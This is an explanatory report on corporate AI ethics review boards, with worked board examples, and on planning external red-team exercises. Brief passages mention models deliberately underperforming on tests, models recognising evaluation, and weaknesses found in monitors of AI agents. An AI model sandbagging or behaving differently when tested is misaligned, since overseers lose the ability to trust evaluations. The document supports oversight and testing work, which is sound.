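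The other case, Copilot Health, answers questions using people's health records and data from wearable devices. Reviewers worried that it might rely on poor sources or answer without enough information. Microsoft's example is a user who mentions calf pain but not a recent long-haul flight. Together, the two can indicate a blood clot. The team therefore designed the product to ask follow-up questions, and more than 250 licensed clinicians, along with members of the public, evaluated it. In May 2026 Microsoft opened it to selected American adults, the group it had studied in its user research.

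Both products went ahead with restrictions. Microsoft does not break down its 450 cases by outcome, so it is unclear how typical these two are. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reported that the company claimed in 2023 to have declined to build and deploy some applications. Even a count of refusals would be slightly misleading, because teams that expect a refusal may never submit a proposal. It would be more informative to know how many proposals reviewers approved unchanged, altered, delayed or stopped.

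### Who or what should do triage

Meta faces the same problem on a larger scale, reviewing an average of 1,800 products, features and data practices a month, according to its *Privacy progress update*. Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*, reported from internal documents that the company would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. A product team would complete a questionnaire and, in most cases, receive an "instant decision" listing the risks and requirements. The team would then confirm for itself that it had met the requirements. Previously, risk assessors had to approve an update before it could go to billions of users. People would still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but the product team would decide whether to request a human review.

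Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and auditing the results, but the documents showed it was considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta". He said that people write rules in advance, for instance about deleting data, and software applies them. He said anything the software flags or the rules do not cover goes to a person. But he confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision.

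The two accounts are closer than they sound. Software that checks every product for a data-deletion schedule will probably do so more reliably than a busy reviewer. The important question is who notices when a case is not routine. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company does not mainly judge them on privacy. He said some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks. If a team describes a new risk in familiar terms, the software may not flag it.

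In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation because technology could now handle routine work, Shibu (2025) reported in *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* puts the reported number at more than 100. Protti (2026), Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for product, writes in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* that by March 2026 AI was doing "a first pass" in most cases. The AI also fills in documents, looks for problems while engineers are still writing code, and suggests remedies, so it does much more than apply rules that people wrote in advance. Experts double-check for accuracy and concentrate on novel and high-impact cases, according to Protti, with manual work as the fallback. Protti claims "dramatically better outcomes" but gives no error rate and does not say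 what share of the first passes experts check.

*Does Meta Care About User Safety?* (Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji, 2025), written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, argues that AI is unsuited to risk assessment. This seems too sweeping. Comparing a product's code with hundreds of legal requirements is tedious, and people miss things. AI can do it while the product is still easy to change. The better objection is that AI that relies on a product team's description will miss whatever the team left out.

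Random audits can easily miss proposals that were wrongly cleared. Suppose a company clears 360 proposals a year without full review, and four of them should have had one. If auditors re-examine a random tenth of the 360, they have about a one-in-three chance of finding any of the four. They would do better to sample heavily from areas where a mistake would be serious, such as healthcare and products for children.

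A sensible rule for the insurer is that software may raise a proposal's risk class but never lower it. Any system that affects access to care goes to the board automatically. For everything else, AI checks the form and the supplier's documents for risks the team did not mention. A compliance officer outside the team clears what is left, but any employee or board member can still refer a proposal to the board. This will produce some false alarms, and the board must have time for them.

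### How many cases a board can hear

Suppose a company receives 400 proposals a year and sends 10% of them to full review. Each of these 40 reviews takes a board member six hours: three to read the file, one for written questions and two in the meeting. That is 240 hours a year for each member, or nearly five hours a week. For a board of nine, the total is 2,160 hours a year, more than one person's full-time job.

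Under its charter, the insurer pays outside board members for about two days a month, or 192 hours a year. That is enough time for 32 full reviews if the board does nothing else. The board has 40 to hear, so someone will be tempted to reclassify eight risky proposals as routine.

Small panels are a better solution. If three members spend the full six hours on a case and the other six spend two hours each, a review takes 30 hours of members' time instead of 54, and the annual load falls to about 133 hours each. But most members then vote on a case they know largely from what three colleagues tell them.

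No part-time board could handle Meta's 1,800 reviews a month. Fully reviewing even a tenth of them would mean 2,160 reviews a year and take each member nearly 13,000 hours. A company of that size needs full-time specialists for most reviews and should reserve its board for the few that raise a new question of principle.

### The evidence file and questions to the team

The evidence file should let members check the team's claims without relying on the team's own summary. In the insurer's case, it contains the supplier's documentation, the test results, the red team's report, the staffing plan, and a page from a patients' organisation. A compliance officer compiles the file and lists anything the supplier refused to provide.

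The most important document reports a test on 10,000 old claims that experienced nurses had independently decided. The system agreed with the nurses on 98.4% of them, and the claims department put this figure on its first slide. A board member asks for the errors by type. The system had recommended refusing 800 of the claims, but the nurses had approved 64 of those. At 5,000 claims a day, the system would wrongly recommend refusing 32 and approving 48. The wrong approvals would cost the insurer money, while the wrong refusals could leave patients without care.

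Members send their questions in writing a week before the meeting, so the team has time to research its answers, which go on file. The home-care nurse on the board asks how the system treats people who have just left hospital. Nobody had checked this, and an engineer would probably not have thought to look at these patients separately. Of the 800 recommended refusals, 200 concerned patients discharged within the previous 30 days, and 36 of these (18%) were wrong, compared with 4.7% of the other 600.

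Other useful questions are less technical, such as whether a patient would know that the system had made a mistake, and what result would persuade the team to switch it off. A team that cannot answer the second question has not decided what would count as failure.

### Deliberation and the vote

The team presents briefly, answers questions and leaves. Each member then writes down a provisional vote and the main reason for it before the discussion, so that a senior member who speaks first is less likely to sway the others. The chair starts the discussion with the most worried member and tries to establish whether people disagree about the facts, which a further test might settle, or about how much risk is acceptable, which only a vote will settle.

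The phrase "a two-thirds majority" is ambiguous because it can mean two thirds of those present or two thirds of all members. If a board of nine meets with only its quorum of six (the minimum number who must attend for a vote to count), a proposal needs four votes under the first reading and six under the second. The table compares both readings with the insurer's rule, which requires five votes regardless of how many members attend.

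| Members present | Two thirds of those present | Two thirds of all members | Insurer's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 votes | 6 votes | 5 votes |
| 7 | 5 votes | 6 votes | 5 votes |
| 8 | 6 votes | 6 votes | 5 votes |
| 9 | 6 votes | 6 votes | 5 votes |

If the board counts only the members present, four of the nine can approve a system that the other five might have opposed. If it counts all members, a bare quorum of six can approve a system only unanimously. A system with exactly six supporters would then pass at a full meeting, but if only six members attend, and attendance is random, the chance that all six are supporters is 1 in 84.

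Basing the threshold on the number of members present also rewards some odd tactics. Suppose seven members attend and four are in favour. The proposal fails because it needs five votes. If one opponent walks out, it needs only four votes out of six and passes. If two walk out, the meeting loses its quorum and cannot hold a vote.

The insurer's fixed number avoids this, but every absence then has the same effect as a vote against. The board can reduce that effect by letting a member who has read the whole file vote in writing, or by postponing a close decision until more members can attend.

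Seven members attend the meeting on the claims system. The department's original plan, to have the system recommend approvals and refusals everywhere from the first day, fails with three votes, while a version with conditions gets six.

### Conditions and written reasons

A condition is useful only if somebody can tell whether the company has met it. "The team will monitor fairness" does not pass that test. The board approves the claims system on these ten conditions:

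| Condition | How the board checks it |
|---|---|
| 1. For three months, the system recommends approvals only. Staff decide all other claims without seeing its view. | The data team compares the hidden recommendations with staff decisions. |
| 2. For the next three months, it may recommend refusals in one region. | The board sees the results before any wider launch. |
| 3. It never recommends refusing a patient who left hospital in the past 30 days. A nurse decides those claims. | Compliance staff test the block every month. |
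| 4. It passes any claim with a missing or unreadable page to an employee. | The red team submits damaged test claims. |
| 5. A named employee reads the claim before refusing it. | Logs show who opened which documents. |
| 6. Home visits already under way continue while a refusal is in dispute. | Compliance staff check 20 disputes a month. |
| 7. Nurses re-examine 50 random recommended refusals a week. If more than 16 are wrong in four weeks, the system goes back to recommending approvals only. | The nurses report directly to the board. |
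| 8. Each refusal letter explains that the insurer used an AI system, and how to appeal. | The patient or carer member reads a sample of letters. |
| 9. The supplier gives 30 days' notice of any change to the model. | The lawyer on the board reads the contract. |
| 10. Approval lapses after 12 months unless the board renews it. | The chair schedules a renewal review in month ten. |

A member first proposed setting the limit in condition 7 at 5%, or ten errors in 200 refusals. But the error rate in the test was already 4.7% among the patients who remain eligible for a recommended refusal, so chance alone would break a 5% limit in about one four-week period in three, and staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms. With a limit of 16 errors, false alarms should occur only once or twice in a hundred periods, while a real rise to 10% would exceed the limit about four times in five. The board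 could catch smaller rises by paying nurses to check more claims.

The charter requires the board to publish written reasons within 30 days. In them, the board states what it decided, which evidence persuaded it, what the strongest objection was and what would change its mind. The carer who voted against the proposal adds a short dissent, arguing that people who need care at home are often too ill to appeal, so a low number of complaints will not show that mistakes are rare. The majority answers that nurses will check a random sample of refusals whether or not anyone complains.

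Reasons are also useful when a project stops. Partnership on AI's *Supporting Corporate Responsibilities with Emerging AI Technologies* describes an unnamed company that built "go" and "no-go" decisions into its product development, which let it explain to investors and others why it had discontinued a project. Past reasons can also speed up triage. Meta turns its experts' decisions on novel products into requirements for later ones. An early mistake can become a rule this way, so each such rule should have a review date.

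### Follow-up and review after a change

Someone outside the project team should report to the board on every condition, because the team has an interest in calling a half-finished safeguard complete. The insurer's compliance officer reports after one month, then every quarter. If the team has missed a condition, the board can extend the deadline, restrict the system or withdraw approval.

Some faults appear only after launch, so a review board should ask beforehand what records the company would need to investigate a fault that nobody has thought of. Outside researchers found that attackers could use Microsoft's Copilot to open files without leaving a trace in the customer's main audit log. Microsoft searched more than 90 million entries in a separate logging system, found no evidence of harm to customers, and fixed the fault. Without that second set of logs, the company could not have checked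 for harm.

Approval covers only the system the board examined. The insurer must return to the board if it wants to use the system for another kind of claim or patient, let the system decide instead of recommend, loosen a condition, or install a new model. A new model is the easiest of these changes to overlook because the screen staff use may look the same.

In month eight, the supplier announces a new model. The claims department calls it a routine update, but the board asks for a repeat of the original test, with 2,000 recent claims added in case the supplier has tuned the model to the old ones. Wrong refusals fall overall but double for claims with handwritten notes from family doctors. After a two-hour review, the board approves the new model for typed claims and leaves those with handwritten notes to staff.

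## How ethics boards fail, and how to judge one

Careful review does little good if the company can bypass it. Google's external council closed before it had met, and Axon announced a different plan from the one its ethics board had studied. Neither failure had much to do with the quality of the ethical reasoning.

### Google's external council, 2019

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the US Department of Defense, and the company responded by publishing a set of AI principles. On 26 March 2019 it announced a council of eight outsiders to advise on hard cases under those principles, such as face recognition. The council's members included Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, and Dyan Gibbens, chief executive of a drone company.

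Within days one of the eight, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, declined the seat. On 1 April a group of employees published a petition to remove James over her public statements about transgender people and immigrants, and more than 2,000 colleagues signed it. Appointing Gibbens so soon after Maven was also provocative. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it.

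The design fault was in the appointment process rather than the choice of people. Google said it wanted diverse views, and any council that covers a wide range of political opinion will include somebody whom many employees dislike. But executives chose all the members, and most staff learned the names when the public did. Nobody could object while a change was still easy to make, and the company had no procedure for deciding a challenge to a member. Once the petition appeared, Google could remove James, ignore 2,000 of its own employees, or close the council. The council also had no significant powers, so people had little to judge it by except its membership.

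### Axon's ethics board, 2022

In 2019 Axon took its ethics board's advice not to put face recognition on police body cameras. The board later spent about a year on a proposal for a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers, the company's electric stun weapons. In May 2022 it voted against the trial by a two-to-one majority.

Later that month a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon announced that it was developing Taser drones for schools, which remote operators would control using live surveillance video. Board members had learned of the announcement shortly beforehand and had pleaded with the company to hold back. When Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, paused the project on 5 June, he already knew that members were leaving. Nine announced their resignations the next day.

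Axon's process was flawed because nothing obliged the company to bring a changed plan back to the board before making it public. The members had examined a small police trial, but a system for schools raised new questions, such as who watches the video and who decides to fire a weapon near children. Under the invented insurer's charter, any change in what a system may recommend must go back to its review board. With a similar rule, Axon could not have used the board's earlier review of drones as an excuse to skip another, though an advisory board could not have enforced the rule.

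Axon then set up an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, which is also advisory and so does not obviously fix the problem. In December 2025 the Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, were testing Axon body cameras with face recognition, the use that the first board had advised against. Barry Friedman, the law professor who had chaired that board, worried that Axon was going ahead without enough public debate or testing. Face recognition has become more accurate since 2019, which may be a good reason to reconsider. But the people who gave the original advice no longer had any standing to judge whether Axon had met their concerns.

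### The record of Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board has lasted much longer, and it publishes enough for outsiders to debate its work. Users who have exhausted Meta's own appeals can ask the Board to review a decision to remove a post or leave it up, and Meta can also refer cases. In an interview with Lawfare, Board member Kenji Yoshino compared the work to judicial review, with Meta's content rules in place of statutes. The Board also checks each decision against international human rights law.

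Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, count more than 200 binding decisions and more than 300 recommendations by the Board. Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, writing as the Board's co-chairs in *Why Don't All Tech Companies Have Independent Oversight?*, say that Meta has kept its promise to uphold the case decisions. This record is a real achievement, but 200 decisions in five and a half years is about three a month, on platforms with billions of users. Most of the Board's influence must therefore come from its recommendations about general rules, which Meta must answer but may reject.

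#### How many recommendations Meta carried out

Yoshino and Lemos write that, by the Board's count, Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part. The Oversight Board's home page, *Improving how Meta treats people and communities around the world* (2024), gave a lower figure in September 2026, with 60% of more than 250 recommendations "implemented or in progress". An outdated home page could explain only part of the gap, because even if Meta had acted on 150 of the first 250 recommendations and on every later one, the share would be only about 70%. Either the two figures are based on different definitions, or Meta has since accepted some of the advice it once declined.

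Meta's own figures are different again. *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) counts 326 recommendations that Meta had responded to by the end of 2025. An appendix gives the status of 89, presumably leaving out those Meta had closed in earlier reports.

| Status in Meta's appendix | Transparency | Policy | Enforcement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 8 | 6 | 7 | 21 |
| In progress | 2 | 34 | 13 | 49 |
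| Long term | 5 | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| No further updates | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Meta had finished less than a quarter of these, and more than half were "in progress". Anyone quoting a success rate for the Board should say which statuses count as success.

A percentage also gives equal weight to a clarified sentence and a major reform. One of the larger changes, listed in the Oversight Board's (2026) annual report for 2024, is the effective end of a blanket ban on using "shaheed", an Arabic word often translated as "martyr", to refer to people Meta has designated as dangerous. Aswad and colleagues credit the Board with a protocol for crises such as wars and riots, and with notices that tell users which rule they have broken. They also describe more than 32 recommendations on "cross-check", a system that gave some high-profile users' posts an extra review. Posts that Meta had already identified as breaking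 the rules stayed up for days during that review.

#### The critics' case

Critics doubted the Board before it had decided a case. Accountable Tech's *Advocacy Groups Release Open Letter Urging Facebook Oversight Board Members* (2020) called on the American members to resign unless they got the power to deal quickly with voter suppression and climate denial on the platform.

Their best evidence came in January 2025, when Meta overhauled its rules. The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025) reports that Meta removed restrictions on calling gay people mentally ill and on calling women property, and stopped scanning proactively for less severe violations. Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta’s Oversight Board to resign in protest* reports that Meta made the changes without the Board's input, and that a coalition of more than 250 advocates, fact-checkers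 and others urged the members to resign together. In The Citizens' *What does Meta’s Oversight Board even do?* (2025), a spokesperson for a rival group of critics says that "the experiment has failed".

The members stayed, and in April 2025 they publicly criticised the overhaul and made 17 recommendations about it. By December, the Board was acknowledging frustrations as well as successes, according to Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work*.

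The critics are right about the biggest decision made during the Board's lifetime. Meta could honour every ruling on individual posts and still rewrite the rules under which the Board makes them, much as Axon could accept advice on cameras and then announce armed drones. But "failed" is too strong, because users gained notices and appeals they had lacked, and few other platforms have to respond publicly to a body of outsiders.

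### What the Board's members propose for AI

On 1 October 2026 the Oversight Board addressed the companies that build AI in an open letter, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). According to Sina Finance's *Meta 监督委员会致 AI 企业公开信称* (2026), the letter's main principles are that an oversight body needs members of varied backgrounds, cannot work in isolation, and must be independent of the companies it oversees.

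*Tying Tech to the Mast* (Nossel, 2026), another member's account of what AI oversight would require, takes its title from Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast before they came within earshot of the Sirens. The equivalent for a company is to give up certain powers while it is still well disposed, because it may not be later. A company that does not do this can publish principles without any means of enforcing them. Yoshino and Lemos cite Nossel's earlier argument that Anthropic's "constitution" for its Claude models sets out principles for their behaviour but has no enforcement mechanism and gives Claude's users no rights.

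Yoshino and Lemos make the most detailed proposal. They want overseers whose decisions bind the company, and a standard that it cannot change for convenience. At a minimum, the body should have:

- funding that the company cannot withdraw
- fixed, staggered terms, with removal only for cause
- members from around the world
- published decisions with reasons
- a defined remit that can adapt to new problems, and a duty to act
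- a clear line between binding decisions and advice, with a public reply from the company to both.

The insurer's charter would fall short on two of these. Its directors set the review board's budget for only three years at a time, and the charter has no provision for staggered terms, so most of the founding members could leave at once. Worldwide membership matters less for a company with patients in one country, where a seat for a patient or carer serves a similar purpose.

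The Oversight Board illustrates why the money matters. GigaLaw's *Meta's Oversight Board Considering Changes Based on AI* describes "dwindling investment" by Meta, though the Board has also announced additional funding from the company. The Board also has an interest in the advice it gives, because it would like to work for companies other than Meta. That doesn't make the advice wrong. *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* (Bell, 2026) describes the Board as trying to extend its influence beyond Meta. According to GigaLaw, Meta had so far declined to move forward with letting it work for others.

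Yoshino and Lemos argue that the technical questions differ but the problem of restraining private power stays the same. Their argument is persuasive for the advice on terms, money and publication, but less so for the advice on timing. If Meta wrongly removes a post, the Board can order it restored and the harm is usually limited, but a developer that releases a dangerous model for anyone to download cannot recall the copies. A board therefore has to review such releases beforehand, when no user has complained and much of the evidence is still a forecast. Human rights law also offers well-developed arguments about speech, but there is no agreed standard for how much risk of a biological attack is acceptable.

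### Whether boards are only publicity

Many critics charge more broadly that ethics boards are for show. They say the company gets favourable coverage when it announces the board and can ignore the members afterwards. The history gives this some support. Google's council followed the protests over Maven, and the Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* describes how the Board arose from widespread condemnation of Facebook in 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal and the company's failures over hate speech in Myanmar.

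A board set up for bad reasons can still be effective, just as a restaurant that cleans its kitchen because of a terrible review still has a clean kitchen. It is better to judge a board by whether it ever makes the company give up something it wants.

Even an advisory board can influence a company's plans. Its members see plans that outsiders have not seen, and they can tell the public what they think. Journalists, customers and the company's own engineers will take a warning more seriously from people who have read the plan. Executives who expect such a warning have a reason to change the plan first. Axon paused its drone project within three days of announcing it, but there was also a public outcry, so it is impossible to say how much the board contributed.

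The threat works only if members are free to publish, can do without the position, and have an audience the company cares about. A stronger threat can backfire when review is voluntary, because companies with more to hide are less likely to apply. TechTarget's *New AI ethics advisory board will deal with challenges* describes a board of 44 experts at Northeastern University that reviews products for outside organisations. The organisations can ignore the board's advice, but the board may publicise its recommendations if the technology is risky. Nigel Duffy, a former AI executive at the accounting firm EY, pointed out that some companies would not want to take sensitive questions to a third party.

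Resignation has a different drawback, since members can use it only once. Axon's members got a pause by resigning, but nobody on the old board was left to examine the company's next idea. The Oversight Board's members stayed in 2025 and kept the right to a public answer to their 17 recommendations, but staying also let Meta keep pointing to its independent board. The better choice depends on how much the members can still change, so they lose little by leaving if the company has stopped showing them its plans.

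### Does ethics review change decisions?

These cases show what can happen, but not how often review improves a plan. For that, the best evidence comes from universities and hospitals.

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review began in 2020. Researchers who applied for certain AI grants had to describe the risks their project posed to society and how they would reduce them. A panel from several disciplines read the statements and could ask for changes, and the university released the money only when the process was complete. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021) report in *Ethics and society review* that the panel handled 41 proposals in its first year. Its most common concerns included harm to minority groups and dual use, the possibility that someone could use the research to cause harm. In a survey, 58% of the researchers who responded felt that the review had influenced the design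 of their project, and all were willing to go through it again.

These results are encouraging, but the 58% is self-reported by the researchers, and "influenced" could mean anything from a new method to an added paragraph. There was no comparison group of similar projects without review, and nobody measured whether the changes prevented any harm.

A company could easily copy the main feature of Stanford's review by withholding a project's budget until the review is finished. But it should expect more resistance than Stanford met, because a product manager whose launch slips by a month may lose a bonus or a customer, while a professor whose grant arrives a month late is only annoyed. It should also expect more proposals that play down the risks.

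#### Would another board decide differently?

Medical research offers a harder test, because many hospitals sometimes have to review the same study. *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (Green, Lowery and colleagues, 2006) followed one study through the ethics committees of 43 American veterans' hospitals. One committee exempted the study, 10 gave it a quicker review, 31 required full review, and one rejected it as too risky. Twelve asked for changes that would have directly increased the risk to participants, and two of those committees insisted on the changes.

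The committees were all applying the same federal regulations, whereas company boards have no common rulebook, so the variation between companies is probably larger. Some of that variation is legitimate, since an insurer and a games studio should not have the same tolerance for error. But the finding is a reason not to treat a board's approval as a measurement of how ethical a product is.

A bigger gap in the evidence is whether ethics review protects people. *A systematic review of the empirical literature evaluating IRBs* (Abbott and Grady, 2011) found plenty of research on how institutional review boards, as these committees are called in America, work and how much they vary. It found very little on whether they protect participants, even though review had been compulsory in medicine for decades. Corporate AI boards are newer and publish less, so their benefit is probably even harder to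 judge.

A company can at least measure its board's consistency. Suppose the insurer sends eight of its 40 full reviews a year to two panels that do not confer. Agreement on six of the eight would be weak evidence of consistency, because two panels that each approved 80% of proposals at random would still agree 68% of the time, or on an average of 5.4 cases out of eight. The insurer would need several years of double reviews to get a meaningful agreement rate. The disagreements would be useful immediately, because each one identifies a question that the board's standards do not settle.

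### What an outsider can check

Journalists, investors and customers cannot sit in on a board's meetings. They can look for the following signs, or ask the company for them.

| Indicator | A good sign | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| When the board saw the plan | It received the full proposal before any announcement or supplier contract | An early briefing may have covered a different plan, as at Axon |
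| Proposals approved unchanged, altered, delayed or refused | The company publishes all four numbers, with examples | Teams may drop bad plans before submission, or count trivial edits as alterations |
| Advice overruled | The company publishes the number and its reasons | Members may learn to recommend only what executives will accept |
| Recommendations carried out | Someone outside the company verifies them | "In progress" can last for years |
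| The year's most important decisions | The board reviewed most of them | The company may keep them outside the board's remit |
| Departures and vacancies | Members leave when their terms end, and successors arrive quickly | Confidentiality agreements may keep unhappy members quiet |
| Money and meetings | The budget covers several years and meetings keep to a schedule | A well-funded board may still see very little |

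Most companies, including Microsoft and IBM, do not publish enough to fill in the table. The Oversight Board is unusually open about its decisions and recommendations, but it would score badly on the fifth row for 2025.

The refusal rate is especially easy to misread. A board that would refuse one proposal in 20 over the long run has about a 13% chance of refusing none in a year with 40 proposals, so one year without a refusal proves little. A year in which it also altered nothing is much more suspicious, because few teams write 40 plans that nine informed people cannot improve. A high refusal rate can also be a bad sign. Teams may be submitting proposals too late to change them, or the board may be blocking useful products because nobody will blame it for a delay.

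An outsider who can ask only one question about an ethics board should ask when the board received a plan and when the company announced it. A company that keeps minutes can give both dates without revealing anything confidential. If a second question is possible, it should be whether the plan changed between those dates. Members of Axon's board could have answered both questions about the company's school drones in a sentence.

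## Planning a red-team exercise and the terms for outside testers

An ethics review board that sees a plan early still needs evidence of how the system behaves, and a red team can supply much of it. The team's findings depend on choices the company makes before testing starts. Even good testers will achieve little if the company gives them the wrong version of the system or a contract that lets it suppress their findings.

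*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes a red-teaming campaign in four steps. The company chooses testers to suit its goals and threat model, decides which version of the model or system they will get, and gives them an interface, instructions and a format for reporting findings. It then turns the results into repeatable tests. Because the paper is OpenAI's account of its own method, it is more reliable as a description of that method than as evidence of how well it works.

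### The question and the threat model

A red-team exercise should start from a decision that its result could change. According to the UK AI Security Institute, France's national institute for AI evaluation recommends identifying that decision first when time and expertise are short. For the invented insurer, "Is the claims system safe?" is a poor question because no test could answer it. "Does the system recommend refusing care that a nurse would approve?" is better because the insurer could delay the launch of refusals if the answer were yes.

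The threat model then describes who could be harmed, by whom or what, and how. These threats vary a lot between products. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's capacity to act autonomously or seek power. Misleading pictures and bias mattered more for DALL-E 3, which generates images.

The threat model should also specify the user. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* points out that an evaluation might represent a typical user, a specialist or a malicious user. Readers cannot interpret the result without knowing which. The insurer has to consider both an honest patient with unusual paperwork and a care agency that bills for visits it never made, because testing for one may reveal nothing about the other.

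According to Ahmad and colleagues, a company's staff usually choose the first areas to test, because they have seen early results and know how the developers built the model. Outsiders then narrow or widen the list. Staff may well list the risks they have already dealt with, so it is worth letting testers spend some of their time on anything they like. For example, testers of GPT-4o's speech feature found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked, which few people would have listed beforehand.

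### Which version to test

OpenAI's paper distinguishes four kinds of access, according to how many safeguards are in place and whether the product is already on sale.

| Version | What testing can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Before release, without safeguards | The model's early abilities and its underlying risks, in time to influence later training | How the product will behave; the model is also harder to use, so testers may miss some abilities |
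| Before release, with some safeguards | Whether the model itself refuses harmful requests, and what later training has added | How safe the finished product will be |
| Before release, with safeguards in the model and the system around it | Whether some of the surrounding protections, such as filters, also work | The effect of monitoring and of action against customers who break the rules, which may start only at launch |
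| After release | How the whole product behaves, including connected tools and enforcement | Any fault in time to protect the first users |

Testing early leaves time for repairs, but later changes to the product may make the results obsolete. Tests close to launch are more realistic, but a delay at that point is expensive. A company that can run only one campaign should probably test the nearly finished product, several weeks before launch.

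A company that buys its AI can rarely get a version without the supplier's safeguards, but it can switch off the ones it added itself. For example, the insurer could test with its block on refusals for recently discharged patients to see whether the block works, and without it to see how many bad refusals the block prevents.

For the most capable models, a thorough test of the finished version may come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons. Some of the most severe risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. Many of these risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. And a model may recognise that it is being tested. The break-in at Hugging Face happened much earlier in development, so tests of a finished model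 could not have caught it. Apollo Research is an evaluation organisation that wants to do embedded work, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the Hugging Face example is hard to rebut.

### How much the testers can see

Two teams can test the same version of a model with very different access. One might only type requests and read the answers, while the other also reads the model's reasoning and the company's internal test results. In a 2024 paper, OpenAI treated this deeper access as useful mainly for other kinds of research.

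A year later, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described giving outside testers more access. Groups testing biological and cybersecurity risks used models with and without safeguards. Several other groups could read the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Reading it can reveal that a model is deliberately doing badly on a test, when the answers alone may not. OpenAI also gave biology experts a "helpful-only" model, trained to answer any request, so they could judge how much it would help a novice.

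The later account also separates red-teaming, which attacks particular safeguards, from other outside work. Those biology experts were doing what OpenAI calls expert probing, in which specialists try realistic tasks from their own field and score how much the model helps. In a methodology review, outsiders check the company's experiments instead of running their own. OpenAI chose a methodology review for gpt-oss, its downloadable models, because it wanted to know what a malicious user could achieve by retraining them, and few outsiders have the computing power to find out. OpenAI changed the experiment in response to the reviewers' advice and published its reasons for rejecting some of their recommendations. This was a sensible use of scarce expertise, although such reviewers must trust the company's description of what it ran.

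Deeper access also makes testers a target for attackers. METR's *Updates* lists two security incidents in 2026 at METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates the most capable models. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A company should give testers only the access their question requires, which is another reason to settle the question first.

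### Time, instructions and findings

A small team can find a lot if its target is narrow. In early 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new weaknesses. In October METR reported a similar result at OpenAI, where one METR employee and one from Redwood Research had also spent three weeks testing.

Showing that a fault is rare takes much longer. Suppose a fault affects one in 200 of the insurer's claims, or 25 a day. Testers who pick claims at random need to check 598 for a 95% chance of finding the fault at least once, because the chance of missing it every time is 0.995 to the power of 598, or just under 5%. Dividing three by the fault rate gives roughly the same number of claims. At ten minutes a claim, the testing would take about 100 hours. For a fault in one claim in 2,000, it would take about 1,000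 hours.

Red teams find faults faster by looking where they expect trouble. But if an insurer's red team finds ten faults by testing a system on 50 hand-picked claims, the insurer learns almost nothing about how often the system fails on ordinary claims. A team that has to find faults and estimate the failure rate also needs to test some randomly chosen cases.

Instructions usually cover what the system does, its existing safeguards, how to use the interface, which risks have priority and how to record results. Ahmad and colleagues describe open-ended instructions for exploring new risks, and instructions that specify areas and threat models for more structured tests. Testers can use a programming interface, which lets them send thousands of cases automatically, or the product's own screen, which shows them what a user would see. The insurer needs both, because a warning in a data file doesn't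 help if the claims employee never sees it.

OpenAI typically asks testers to record the exact request and response, the type of problem, its severity on a set scale, and how they judged that severity. This explanation is especially helpful if the company later disputes the rating. The record should also identify the system version, or engineers may waste days trying to reproduce a fault that an update has already removed.

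### Contract terms for outsiders

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says outside assessments can confirm a developer's safety claims, supply expertise the developer lacks and add independence. Whether they add independence depends largely on the contract.

#### Pay

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or free use of its models, though some decline payment. It never makes payment depend on the result. This rule is necessary, but a tester who hopes for another contract next year still has a reason to please the company. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund instead. That would make testers less dependent on any one company, provided the companies did not choose who got the money.

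Unpaid testers can have a conflict of interest too. OpenAI warns in its paper that early access to a model may give these testers an advantage over competitors in research or business, and they could lose it by annoying the company.

#### Confidentiality

Testers usually sign a non-disclosure agreement because serious testing requires access to secrets. The agreement's definition of confidential information is important. In contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025, confidential information includes the outputs of any model not yet public and what testers discover from it. One excerpt also includes the terms of the agreement itself, so a tester bound by it would need permission to disclose them.

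The excerpts define "non-public" to include individual versions of a model. A fault that testers find in a version without safeguards may stay confidential even after the finished product goes on sale, because the company never released that version. Under one excerpt, confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets.

#### Legal protection

Testers who deliberately make a system misbehave may break its terms of use and, in some countries, laws against computer misuse. The contract should therefore contain a safe harbour, in which the company promises not to sue testers or close their accounts if they act in good faith and stay within the agreed scope. The company can give up only its own rights, so if the insurer's system runs on a supplier's model in a third company's data centre, the testers may need permission from all three.

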